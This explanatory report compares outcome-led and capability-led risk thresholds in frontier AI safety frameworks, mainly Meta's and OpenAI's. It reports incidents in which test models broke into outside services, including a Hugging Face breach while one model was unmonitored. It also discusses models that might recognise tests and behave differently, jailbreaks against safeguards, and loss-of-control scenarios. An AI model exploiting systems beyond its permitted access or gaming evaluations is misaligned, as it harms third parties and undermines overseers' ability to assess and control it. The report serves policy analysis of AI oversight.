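# Outcomes-led and capability-led risk thresholds for frontier AI

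## Safety frameworks, thresholds and what they are anchored on

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those it finds. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Most developers write about cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI systems that act on their own in ways people may not be able to control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary.

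A developer's safety framework has to set the point at which a model becomes too risky to build or release without extra protection. Most developers base this threshold on what the model can do. For example, they may require extra protection if a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without help. Meta instead lists the catastrophes it wants to prevent and asks how much a given model would help to cause one. Meta claims that this makes the framework more durable and directs effort to the worst risks. The claim seems plausible, but much depends on the purpose of the threshold.

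### The Seoul commitments

Some developers had safety frameworks before 2024, but companies were not generally expected to have one until May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, G42, Naver and Zhipu.ai. According to the UK Government's press release, those without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

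Signatories' central promise is to set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, AGORA's archive copy of the official text, 2024). They also have to explain how they chose these thresholds, track how close their models are to them, and give specific examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. Trusted outsiders, including the company's home government where appropriate, should have a say in where the thresholds lie.

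The wording about mitigation means that the thresholds apply to residual risk, the risk that remains once the developer has applied its safeguards. A signatory may therefore go on developing or releasing a dangerous model, but only if it judges that the residual risk will stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can bring the risk that low, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. This promise is strong on paper, but it is voluntary, and the company itself judges whether the risk is low enough.

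The commitments also leave open what a threshold should consist of. Companies may define theirs by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, provided that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The Seoul commitments call for a limit on risk, which depends on more than a model's capabilities. For example, a model's ability to help design a toxin creates a risk only if somebody would use it and also has the necessary laboratory, materials and patience. A company that defines its threshold by capabilities is therefore using a proxy for risk, and has to argue or assume that the proxy is accurate. A threshold based on outcomes is closer to what the commitments call for, but outcomes are much harder to measure.

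As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, in what the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* calls the first agreement of its kind. Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' thresholds were still ad hoc, with limited justification, and that outsiders often could not compare or audit them. These problems matter more now because laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require safety frameworks.

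### What a threshold does

A threshold specifies how much of something is enough to trigger a decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site about an expert discussion at the summit in France, opens with the question of how many hot days make a heatwave. There is no natural cutoff, but city officials need one to decide when to send help to elderly residents.

Much of a threshold's value comes from setting it in advance. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives two reasons. The first is that protection against the worst kinds of misuse may be slow and expensive to put in place, so a developer needs early notice that it will need it. The second is that safety decisions tend to become ad hoc without a threshold. A company that waits until the model is finished will also be weighing the danger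 against a launch date.

Crossing a threshold may require the developer to test the model further, add safeguards, or stop. Safeguards are any measures that make a dangerous model less likely to lead to harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who gets access, or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, which it did in cybersecurity. Two days later,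 OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, which it outlined in *Safety overview* (2026).

To set a sensible threshold, a developer needs some idea of how the harm would come about. Threat modelling identifies who or what could cause the harm, and by which steps. For an attack on a hospital network, the developer would ask who might try it (a criminal gang, a state), what they would have to do (get in, move from machine to machine, lock up the records) and where an AI model would help them. A threat scenario is a description of one such course of events, and an enabling capability is any ability the model must have for the scenario to succeed.

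A model's uplift is the improvement in someone's ability to complete a task when they have access to the model, compared with a stated baseline. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine, and 25 in 100 complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 22 in 100 could already complete the task with an older AI model, the new model's uplift over that baseline is only 3 points. Readers therefore need to know the baseline to interpret a claim that a model provides "no significant uplift".

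### Four ways to draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 7 February 2025 distinguished four types of threshold: compute, capability, quantified risk and outcome. It gave a drawback for all but the last. The weakness listed below for outcome thresholds comes from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of the company's policy. Meta concedes in it that the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex, with many elements outside the model, and that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

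| Type of threshold | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power went into training the model | Small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless, so it works at best as a first filter |
| Capability | What the model is able to do | Taken alone, it can miss how people would use the system after release |
| Outcome | How far the model would help to bring about a listed harm, by way of a threat scenario | Much of the path to the harm lies outside the model, and the list of scenarios may have gaps |
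| Quantified risk | How probable a harm of a given size is | Nobody can yet estimate this reliably for frontier AI |

The measures further down the table are closer to what people care about, but harder to take. A developer can know a model's compute before testing anything, but has to run tests to measure a capability. To assess an outcome, it also needs an account of what would happen in the world, and to quantify risk it needs probabilities as well. Aviation regulators can work with such probabilities because they have data and know how aircraft fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, wants the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. There is little such data or knowledge for frontier AI, although some experts at the OECD discussion objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people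 started to discuss thresholds for it.

The Forum calls capability thresholds the most common type and an effective compromise, since they are closer to risk than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The first claim is not disputed. METR, a research organisation, compared twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found capability thresholds in nine, according to the count that Anterola and colleagues cite.

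The Forum cites one company, Meta, as an example of outcome thresholds, and Meta had set out its approach only four days before the date of the brief. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also leaves outcome thresholds out of its key terms. The omission does not count against outcome thresholds, because the 166 experts answered in September and October 2024, months before Meta published. Outcome thresholds are newer than the alternatives, though, with one prominent user and less outside scrutiny.

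The experts in the survey generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. For example, crossing one might lead a developer to examine a system more closely, and crossing another might lead it to hold back a release. The experts also widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable. The Forum thinks outcome thresholds may provide a conceptual link between capability and quantified risk.

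### One model, two questions

A hypothetical model is very good at finding flaws in software, including zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. It can often write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

With a capability-led threshold, the developer defines a capability and tests whether the model has it. OpenAI's definition of High, as Anterola and colleagues reproduce it from the 2025 text, includes "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Testers can give the model realistic software, tools and time, and see what it breaks into. If it does well enough, it has reached the level. Nobody has to work out who would use the model to attack whom, or what would happen next.

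An outcomes-led threshold depends on whether the model would contribute materially to an attack with catastrophic results. One example on Meta's list is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in current popular software, resulting in large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The tests may look much like those for a capability-led threshold, since Meta names the ability to find and exploit flaws in complex, real-world code as an enabling capability. But a good score is not enough to show that the model could bring about the outcome. In Meta's scenario, the flaws would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average, and the model finds and exploits them for significantly less money or time than anyone could without frontier AI.

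Suppose everything the model finds is real and useful to an attacker, but a good human team could find the same kind of thing within a week. A developer using OpenAI's wording would probably have to conclude that the model meets the threshold. Under Meta's scenario it does not, although another entry on Meta's list, about making damaging attacks cheaper, might still apply.

The opposite can also happen, at least in principle. A model that needs an expert to steer it at every step might fall short of OpenAI's High level because so little of the work is automatic. It might still cut the cost of a very damaging attack for a capable criminal group that could supply the expert. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes developers for often leaving unclear whether they are assessing the model's raw capability or what a user can do with it, and in the second case, whether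 that user is a novice or an expert. The assessment result for a model that needs expert steering could depend on which user the developer assumes.

Anterola and colleagues find the same kind of split between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepMind's framework is organised around capabilities, but its cyber threshold refers to uplift that brings "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting DeepMind's threshold. This comparison is based on the wording of the two frameworks, not on evidence about any actual model. The split arises because expected harm depends on more than a model's capabilities. Anterola and colleagues calculate it from the number of attacks, the chance that each one succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. Laboratory tests mainly help estimate the chance of success. The number of attacks depends partly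 on who has access to the model, which can change in a day if the developer releases the weights, even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

A developer could link a capability threshold to a harm by explaining why the capability would lead to that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* states that many frameworks do not make this link explicit. When a model crosses a capability threshold under such a framework, outsiders cannot tell whether its developer also expects it to contribute to a catastrophe.

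## How Meta's framework gets from an outcome to a release decision

Meta links capability to harm in its procedure by starting with the harm and then deciding what to test. The current procedure comes from version 2 of the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta dates to 7 April 2026. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the same standards apply whether it keeps a model inside its own products, gives other developers controlled access, or releases the weights.

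Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (October 2026) refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so the company may have renamed or revised the policy since April. The risk levels reported for those models in Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) still match the ones in version 2.

### Working back from the outcome

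Version 2 of Meta's framework lists eight catastrophic outcomes. Three involve cyberattacks or fraud, three involve chemical or biological weapons, and two involve loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Each outcome must meet four criteria to be listed, including that Meta can describe and simulate a path that leads to it.

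One entry is a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and that AI has made substantially easier or cheaper. The loss-of-control entries describe failures of oversight rather than the harm that might follow. For example, Meta might lose the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deploying it. Meta's reason is that nobody can foresee many of the eventual harms, but many of the paths to them involve the same few failures. Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow, so the "outcome" here is a step towards one.

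Meta then does threat modelling in workshops with its own experts and, where it thinks appropriate, outside ones. For some risks it also needs government officials, who have knowledge that companies lack. In the scenario for the cyberattack above, the attacker breaks into an organisation whose security is typical of its kind, perhaps to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets, and does so with significantly less money or time than anyone would need without frontier AI. The comparison matters because criminals already carry out attacks like this.

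Meta derives the enabling capabilities from the scenario. Here they include running an intrusion from start to finish without setting off alarms, and mapping a complex network much faster than a professional could. Meta also looks at propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. For example, a model may be able to deceive its testers but rarely try. Propensities matter most for loss of control, because there may be no human attacker with bad intentions.

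Meta now has a list of capabilities to test, as it would with a capability-led threshold, but each capability is on the list because a scenario depends on it. Meta has a reason to stop testing for a capability if its scenario turns out to be unrealistic, and may have to add capabilities if experts think of a new scenario.

### Testing without safeguards

Meta starts to assess a model before training is finished. It estimates what the planned model will be able to do by comparing it with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies'. If the model then does better than expected, or starts to show an enabling capability, Meta tests it further.

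When testers determine a model's risk level, they aim to find an upper bound on the risk, so they typically use a version without safeguards. If a model refuses to write malware, testers learn little about whether it could. They may therefore use a version that Meta has trained not to refuse, and give it tools, plenty of computing time, and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a long task in steps). They also read the records of failed attempts, in case a small fix would have led to success.

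How much the testers enhance a model depends on how Meta plans to release it. In cybersecurity, they test the base model for internal use, add tools if Meta will offer the model in its apps or to outside developers, and also train it further if outsiders will be able to do so. A rating therefore applies to a model in a particular setting. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* rates Muse Spark as a chat interface within Meta AI, the company's assistant, so the rating would not apply to a release of the model's weights.

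Meta has no fixed set of tests. It begins with tests meant to show that a danger is absent, and moves on to more realistic and expensive ones only if the model does well. The later tests may include uplift studies and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Meta withholds some tests from the teams that train its models so that they cannot train a model to do well on them. It also considers whether a model can recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

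### The three levels

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use these results to assign one of three levels. A single threat scenario is enough to put a model at the high or critical level.

| Level | Condition | What Meta has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | It may deploy the model, with security and safeguards that depend on the release plan |
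| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Restrict access to the weights, and deploy only if tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Continuing to develop the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | Restrict access to the weights, and neither deploy nor continue development unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |

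A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. The main standard in 2025 was whether a model uniquely enables a scenario, which requires it to be an "essential controlling factor".

If the danger comes from deployment, Meta can hold the model back while it works on safeguards. Holding it back does not help if the model could contribute to a catastrophe during training or testing. Somebody could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could do harm on its own. Meta could guard against this by giving very few people access to the weights, but it argues that active development cannot continue that way because larger teams need to work with the model. A model that could contribute to a catastrophe during development is therefore a critical risk, and Meta has to make development safe before continuing.

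A model can cause harm before release, as a test in the summer of 2026 showed on a scale far short of catastrophe. A configuration error gave a Meta model internet access, and the model found and exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to Techlusive's *After OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta confirms AI model exploited vulnerability* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters. Meta blamed the test setup and said the model had not escaped from a secure environment. Deciding not to release the model would not have prevented the incident.

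The line between high and critical is less clear than it looks in the table. A thief who stole a model rated high during development would get it without most of its safeguards, and could do at least as much harm as someone using the released version. Every model rated high would then be critical unless Meta could assume that theft was unlikely. The distinction seems to depend partly on how good Meta's security is, and Meta gives no measure of that.

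As written, Meta's promise to protect model weights is also weaker for critical models than for high-level models, which are less dangerous. Meta promises to protect a critical model's weights only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", but doesn't attach that qualification to high-level models. This may be a drafting slip.

The other route to critical, through deployment, does not quite fit the order of the procedure. Meta is supposed to assign the level before it considers safeguards, but this condition requires it to judge whether safeguards could work. Meta could probably avoid a critical rating on this route by changing its release plan. A risk that Meta cannot mitigate once anyone can download the weights may be manageable if people can only use the model through Meta's servers.

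### A cyber example

In a hypothetical example, Meta wants to offer a model through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The example uses the scenario described above, an attack on an organisation's network.

The testers start with "simple" challenges, which have a single target and few defences. Some may come from hacking competitions for professionals, so they are simple only compared with a real attack. The model has to solve them without guidance. Its score is pass@10, the probability that it solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts.

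Say that there are four categories of challenge and the model scores 45%, 58%, 66% and 71%. All four scores are below 75%, so Meta rates the model moderate or lower for this deployment and does not need to run more realistic tests. A later version scores 82% in one category and does no better in the others. One category is enough, so the new version is provisionally high, and Meta may not go ahead with the deployment until it has finished the harder tests. (Meta's wording of one of these rules is garbled, but the rules around it make the meaning clear.)

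A model can score 75% even if it fails most of its attempts. If it has the same chance *p* of solving any challenge on any attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. A model that fails six times out of seven could therefore trigger the harder tests. So could a model that always solves 30 out of 40 challenges and never solves the other ten. Counting the best of ten attempts makes sense if an attacker can easily keep trying.

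In the harder tests, the model faces a realistic network of several machines with standard defences. Meta's example of a high result is that the model completes at least one such challenge from start to finish within ten attempts, without triggering any alerts. If the hypothetical model does this, its high rating stands. If it does not, and nothing else in the tests is worrying, the rating presumably drops to moderate or lower. Meta describes the standard as "reliable and consistent success", but one success in ten attempts is hardly reliable. The example is the more cautious standard, and a company keen to release a model might be tempted to require reliable success instead.

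The numbers do not cover all of cybersecurity. For zero-days, Meta's example of a high result is a working demonstration that the model can exploit a critical flaw in popular software, where an attack could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Testers can see whether the demonstration works, but someone still has to judge what an attacker could do with it. For large-scale scams, Meta plans to find out what holds scammers back and set thresholds for each obstacle a model might remove. It gives no number for the critical level.

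The 75% rule also depends on the assumption that a model which fails the simple challenges could not help much in a real attack. This may be wrong for a model that needs expert steering, like the one that might fall short of OpenAI's High level but still help a criminal group. It would probably score badly without guidance, and Meta could then rate it moderate or lower with no further tests. An outcomes-led threshold ought to be good at catching this case, but the first test measures what the model can do by itself, so Meta might never measure how much time or money it would save an attacker. Meta can still run more tests than its rules require.

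### Safeguards, residual risk and approval

To release a model at the high level, Meta has to add safeguards and show that they work. The API model might need input and output filters and customer identity checks, as well as refusal training and monitoring. Meta also promises to consider other ways of deploying a model with strong cyber capabilities, such as giving access to major software providers and other defenders.

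Testers then try to get past the safeguards. For a model behind an API, they assume an attacker who uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. For open weights, they also assume an attacker who can retrain the model. An attacker who can retrain the model is much harder to stop, so a model might be acceptable behind an API but not as a download.

Meta gives an example of a pass mark for biological weapons using BioTIER, which tests whether models refuse to give information that could support the development of such weapons. A model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks on its safeguards. A model could therefore meet this criterion while giving unsafe answers to 60% of requests made under those attacks. Meta has other criteria and may raise the percentages where the risk is greater,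 and an unsafe answer does not always give much practical help to someone planning a biological attack. But Meta still needs a further argument to show that a model meeting these percentages could not substantially contribute to such an attack.

The assessment of residual risk is supposed to provide that argument. It is usually another threat modelling exercise, in which Meta returns to the scenarios and assesses how much the model would contribute with its safeguards in place. The evidence includes the earlier test results, the checks on the safeguards, and any incidents with similar models. Meta can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards, or approve the release. In July 2026, it approved the release of Muse Spark 1.1 after concluding that safeguards had reduced a possible high risk in two areas to moderate or lower, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

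Meta also considers a model's benefits, though it admits they are hard to quantify and gives no formula for weighing them against the risks. Under the current rules, large benefits would not justify releasing a model whose residual risk is high.

Meta's framework is not entirely clear about who can approve a deployment. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve it. In another, the Director carries out the process and deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. Since the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, the practical question is whether the Director can approve a release alone.

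Alexandr Wang was Meta's Chief AI Officer in November 2026, when he warned publicly that people might lose control of superintelligent AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He may well take the risks seriously, but anyone in that job presumably also has to release models, and nobody outside Meta can veto a release. The board of directors oversees compliance, and an internal governance team periodically reviews the company's risk management. Employees can report violations anonymously to the governance team, but the same two officers also receive those reports.

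### Judgement and withheld details

The officers also rely on many judgements made earlier in the process. The experts in the workshops decide which scenarios to include, and if they overlook a route to a catastrophe, Meta could give a risk rating of moderate or lower to a model that enables it.

Meta's framework also requires a judgement about what counts as a material factor, because it does not specify how large a contribution has to be. Its cyber scenarios refer to "significantly less cost and/or time", which could mean a saving of 20% or 90%, and it does not quantify "significant financial loss". In practice, the people who design the tests settle much of this when they choose the tasks and the pass marks. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the commitments in the 2025 version as "very high-level". The cyber cut-offs in version 2 are an improvement,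 since an outsider can at least argue about whether 75% is the right number. There is no comparable figure for how much help with a biological weapon would make a model high-risk before safeguards.

Meta does not publish the full steps of its threat scenarios or all the capabilities they require, because it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. This caution is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a small group could make a biological weapon, including where such groups usually get stuck, would help people trying to make one.

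But an outsider would need the missing details to check the reasoning. One of Meta's biological scenarios involves upgrading a weaker agent to match the most dangerous known ones, and another involves developing a new agent with significant new capabilities. Meta publishes the same examples of enabling capabilities for both: PhD-level knowledge of the relevant specialties, and the ability to design and carry out work with biological design tools. A reader cannot tell which test result would point to one scenario rather than the other, or whether Meta has tested the step that is hardest for an attacker.

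Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each closed or open release of a frontier model, and these reports should fill some of the gap. They are supposed to include the test results, the reasons for the rating and, as far as is safe, the reasons for any redactions. An outsider can use them to check whether a model passed the tests that Meta chose. An independent reviewer would have to see the full scenarios in confidence to judge whether those were the right tests. Meta involves outside experts in some of its threat modelling, but it decides when to do so, and the framework does not require them to publish their conclusions.

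## Capability-led thresholds and the outcomes behind them

To check one of Meta's ratings, an outsider has to know the threat scenario behind it. A capability-led threshold is easier to check, because the developer publicly describes what a dangerous model could do, and testers can see whether a given model does it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built their frameworks around such thresholds. These thresholds still depend on ideas about catastrophe, so they differ less from Meta's outcomes-led approach than the names suggest.

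### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

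The 2025 version covers three kinds of capability, each with two levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat without human intervention |
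| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

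OpenAI gives two signs that a model has fully automated AI research. The first is that the model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This sign is unusually precise, but OpenAI would see it only months after the model crossed the threshold. The second sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", would appear earlier but is much vaguer.

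OpenAI starts with automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a capability level. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the capability. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and give it the best tools they have. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as red teaming or a laboratory study.

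The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It considers the quality of the tests as well as the scores, so a score above the indicative threshold is not enough on its own. The group also recommends what to do next. OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI treats the result of each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get better results from it. Meta aims for an upper bound. The two companies test in much the same way, so they may differ mostly in how they interpret the results. OpenAI's interpretation seems safer, because a model that falls short of a threshold in March could reach it in September if somebody has written better software around it.

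### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a similar structure with different names. In June 2025, Anthropic had "Capability Thresholds" and Google had "Critical Capability Levels", according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

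These definitions are capability-led to different degrees. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes the ability to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", which testers can look for without considering who would use the model. Anthropic's threshold specifies a kind of user. DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so someone has to judge how much harm would follow, which makes it nearly outcomes-led.

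When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, this meant a "Safeguards Assessment". The Frontier Model Forum notes that all three companies had kept the option to require less if competitors did less. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

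OpenAI can relax its safeguards for the same reason, but only if it assesses that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the competitor. These are sensible conditions, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. A capability threshold can therefore stay the same while the developer applies weaker safeguards to models that cross it.

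### The case for starting from capabilities

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, argues for capability-led thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). A tripwire capability is one that should trigger particular safeguards if a model has it. An example is the ability to talk a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer commits to having the safeguards ready by the time a model has the capability, and to delaying the model if they are not.

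One advantage of such a commitment is that people who disagree about the risk can still accept it. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help a novice make a biological weapon can promise safeguards for a model that can, because they expect never to have to provide them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a trigger of this kind also keeps a developer from paying for safeguards long before it needs them or starting on them too late.

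Testers can also look for a capability before anyone uses it to cause harm, which matters most for irreversible harms. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from each crash, but a developer cannot learn about engineered pandemics that way. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give this as a reason to plan safeguards in advance.

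Capabilities are also easier to forecast than catastrophes. A developer can compare the test scores of successive models to estimate when one will reach a threshold, but there is no series of AI-enabled catastrophes to extrapolate from. OpenAI uses such forecasts to begin work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if nobody has formally decided that it has.

But testing prevents harm only if the test itself is safe, and a capability threshold gives little protection against a capability that the developer does not expect. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

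OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing well. The company estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The new rule is itself capability-led, but it depends on a model's general ability rather than on a test for a particular danger. It could therefore have covered a model whose cyber skills OpenAI had misjudged.

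Outsiders can in principle check a capability, but like the developer's own testers, they need a version of the model without its safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' safeguards, monitoring and alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend.

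Precise thresholds may also be easier to enforce. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A court could more easily decide whether a developer had released a model above a stated capability level than whether it had released one that would materially contribute to a catastrophe.

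### How Astra reached the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is an example of a capability-led decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It based this on expert assessments and on test results from the previous few days. It then ran more tests.

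One of these was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore made a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for.

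Experts also tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra combined several previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file. In the operating system, it found a way to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

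The evidence is impressive, but the conclusion still required judgement. The first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published results cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. It seems reasonable to infer that a model that can break into these could break into many other systems, since so much else runs on them. An outsider disputing the rating would probably question that inference first.

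OpenAI did not have to estimate how many people an attack might kill or how much it would cost. Under Meta's framework, the same exploits would probably have provided most of the evidence needed for a high rating, but the assessors would also have had to judge how much damage an attacker could do with them.

The threshold was less useful as a guide to what should happen next. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached it before the update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already criticized the framework for generally not stating how sure the company had to be that its safeguards would work.

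OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back some larger runs for longer. It set out the stricter requirements in blog posts. It announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. As part of the evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the framework contains no figure that an outsider could compare it with.

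### Where the capabilities come from

OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For each kind of capability, the company develops a threat model of how such harm could occur, then sets the thresholds where the risk would meaningfully increase. Its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track draw partly on Meta's framework.

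Each published capability threshold comes with a stated risk. At the Critical biological level, OpenAI is concerned that more people could create a new threat as severe as the worst known biological agents, which could cause millions of deaths. At the Critical cyber level, it is concerned that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. Without that risk, there would be no obvious reason to set the cyber threshold at zero-days in "many" critical systems instead of one.

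The link between capability and outcome is looser for AI self-improvement. OpenAI worries that if AI research became fully automated, new capabilities and risks could appear faster than people can identify and deal with them, and that people might lose control of the system. It does not describe a particular disaster that would follow. Meta's entries on loss of control also describe a failure of oversight that might lead to many different harms.

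OpenAI considers outcomes again once a model has crossed a threshold. It works out how severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, matches safeguards to each route, and assesses the residual risk. The two main routes it considers are a malicious user and a model that causes the harm on its own. Meta does something similar when it returns to its threat scenarios before a release. The main difference is in the middle of the process, where OpenAI decides a model's level by what the model can do.

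OpenAI made a more purely capability-led proposal in late 2026. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a blog post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The capability measures would include perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

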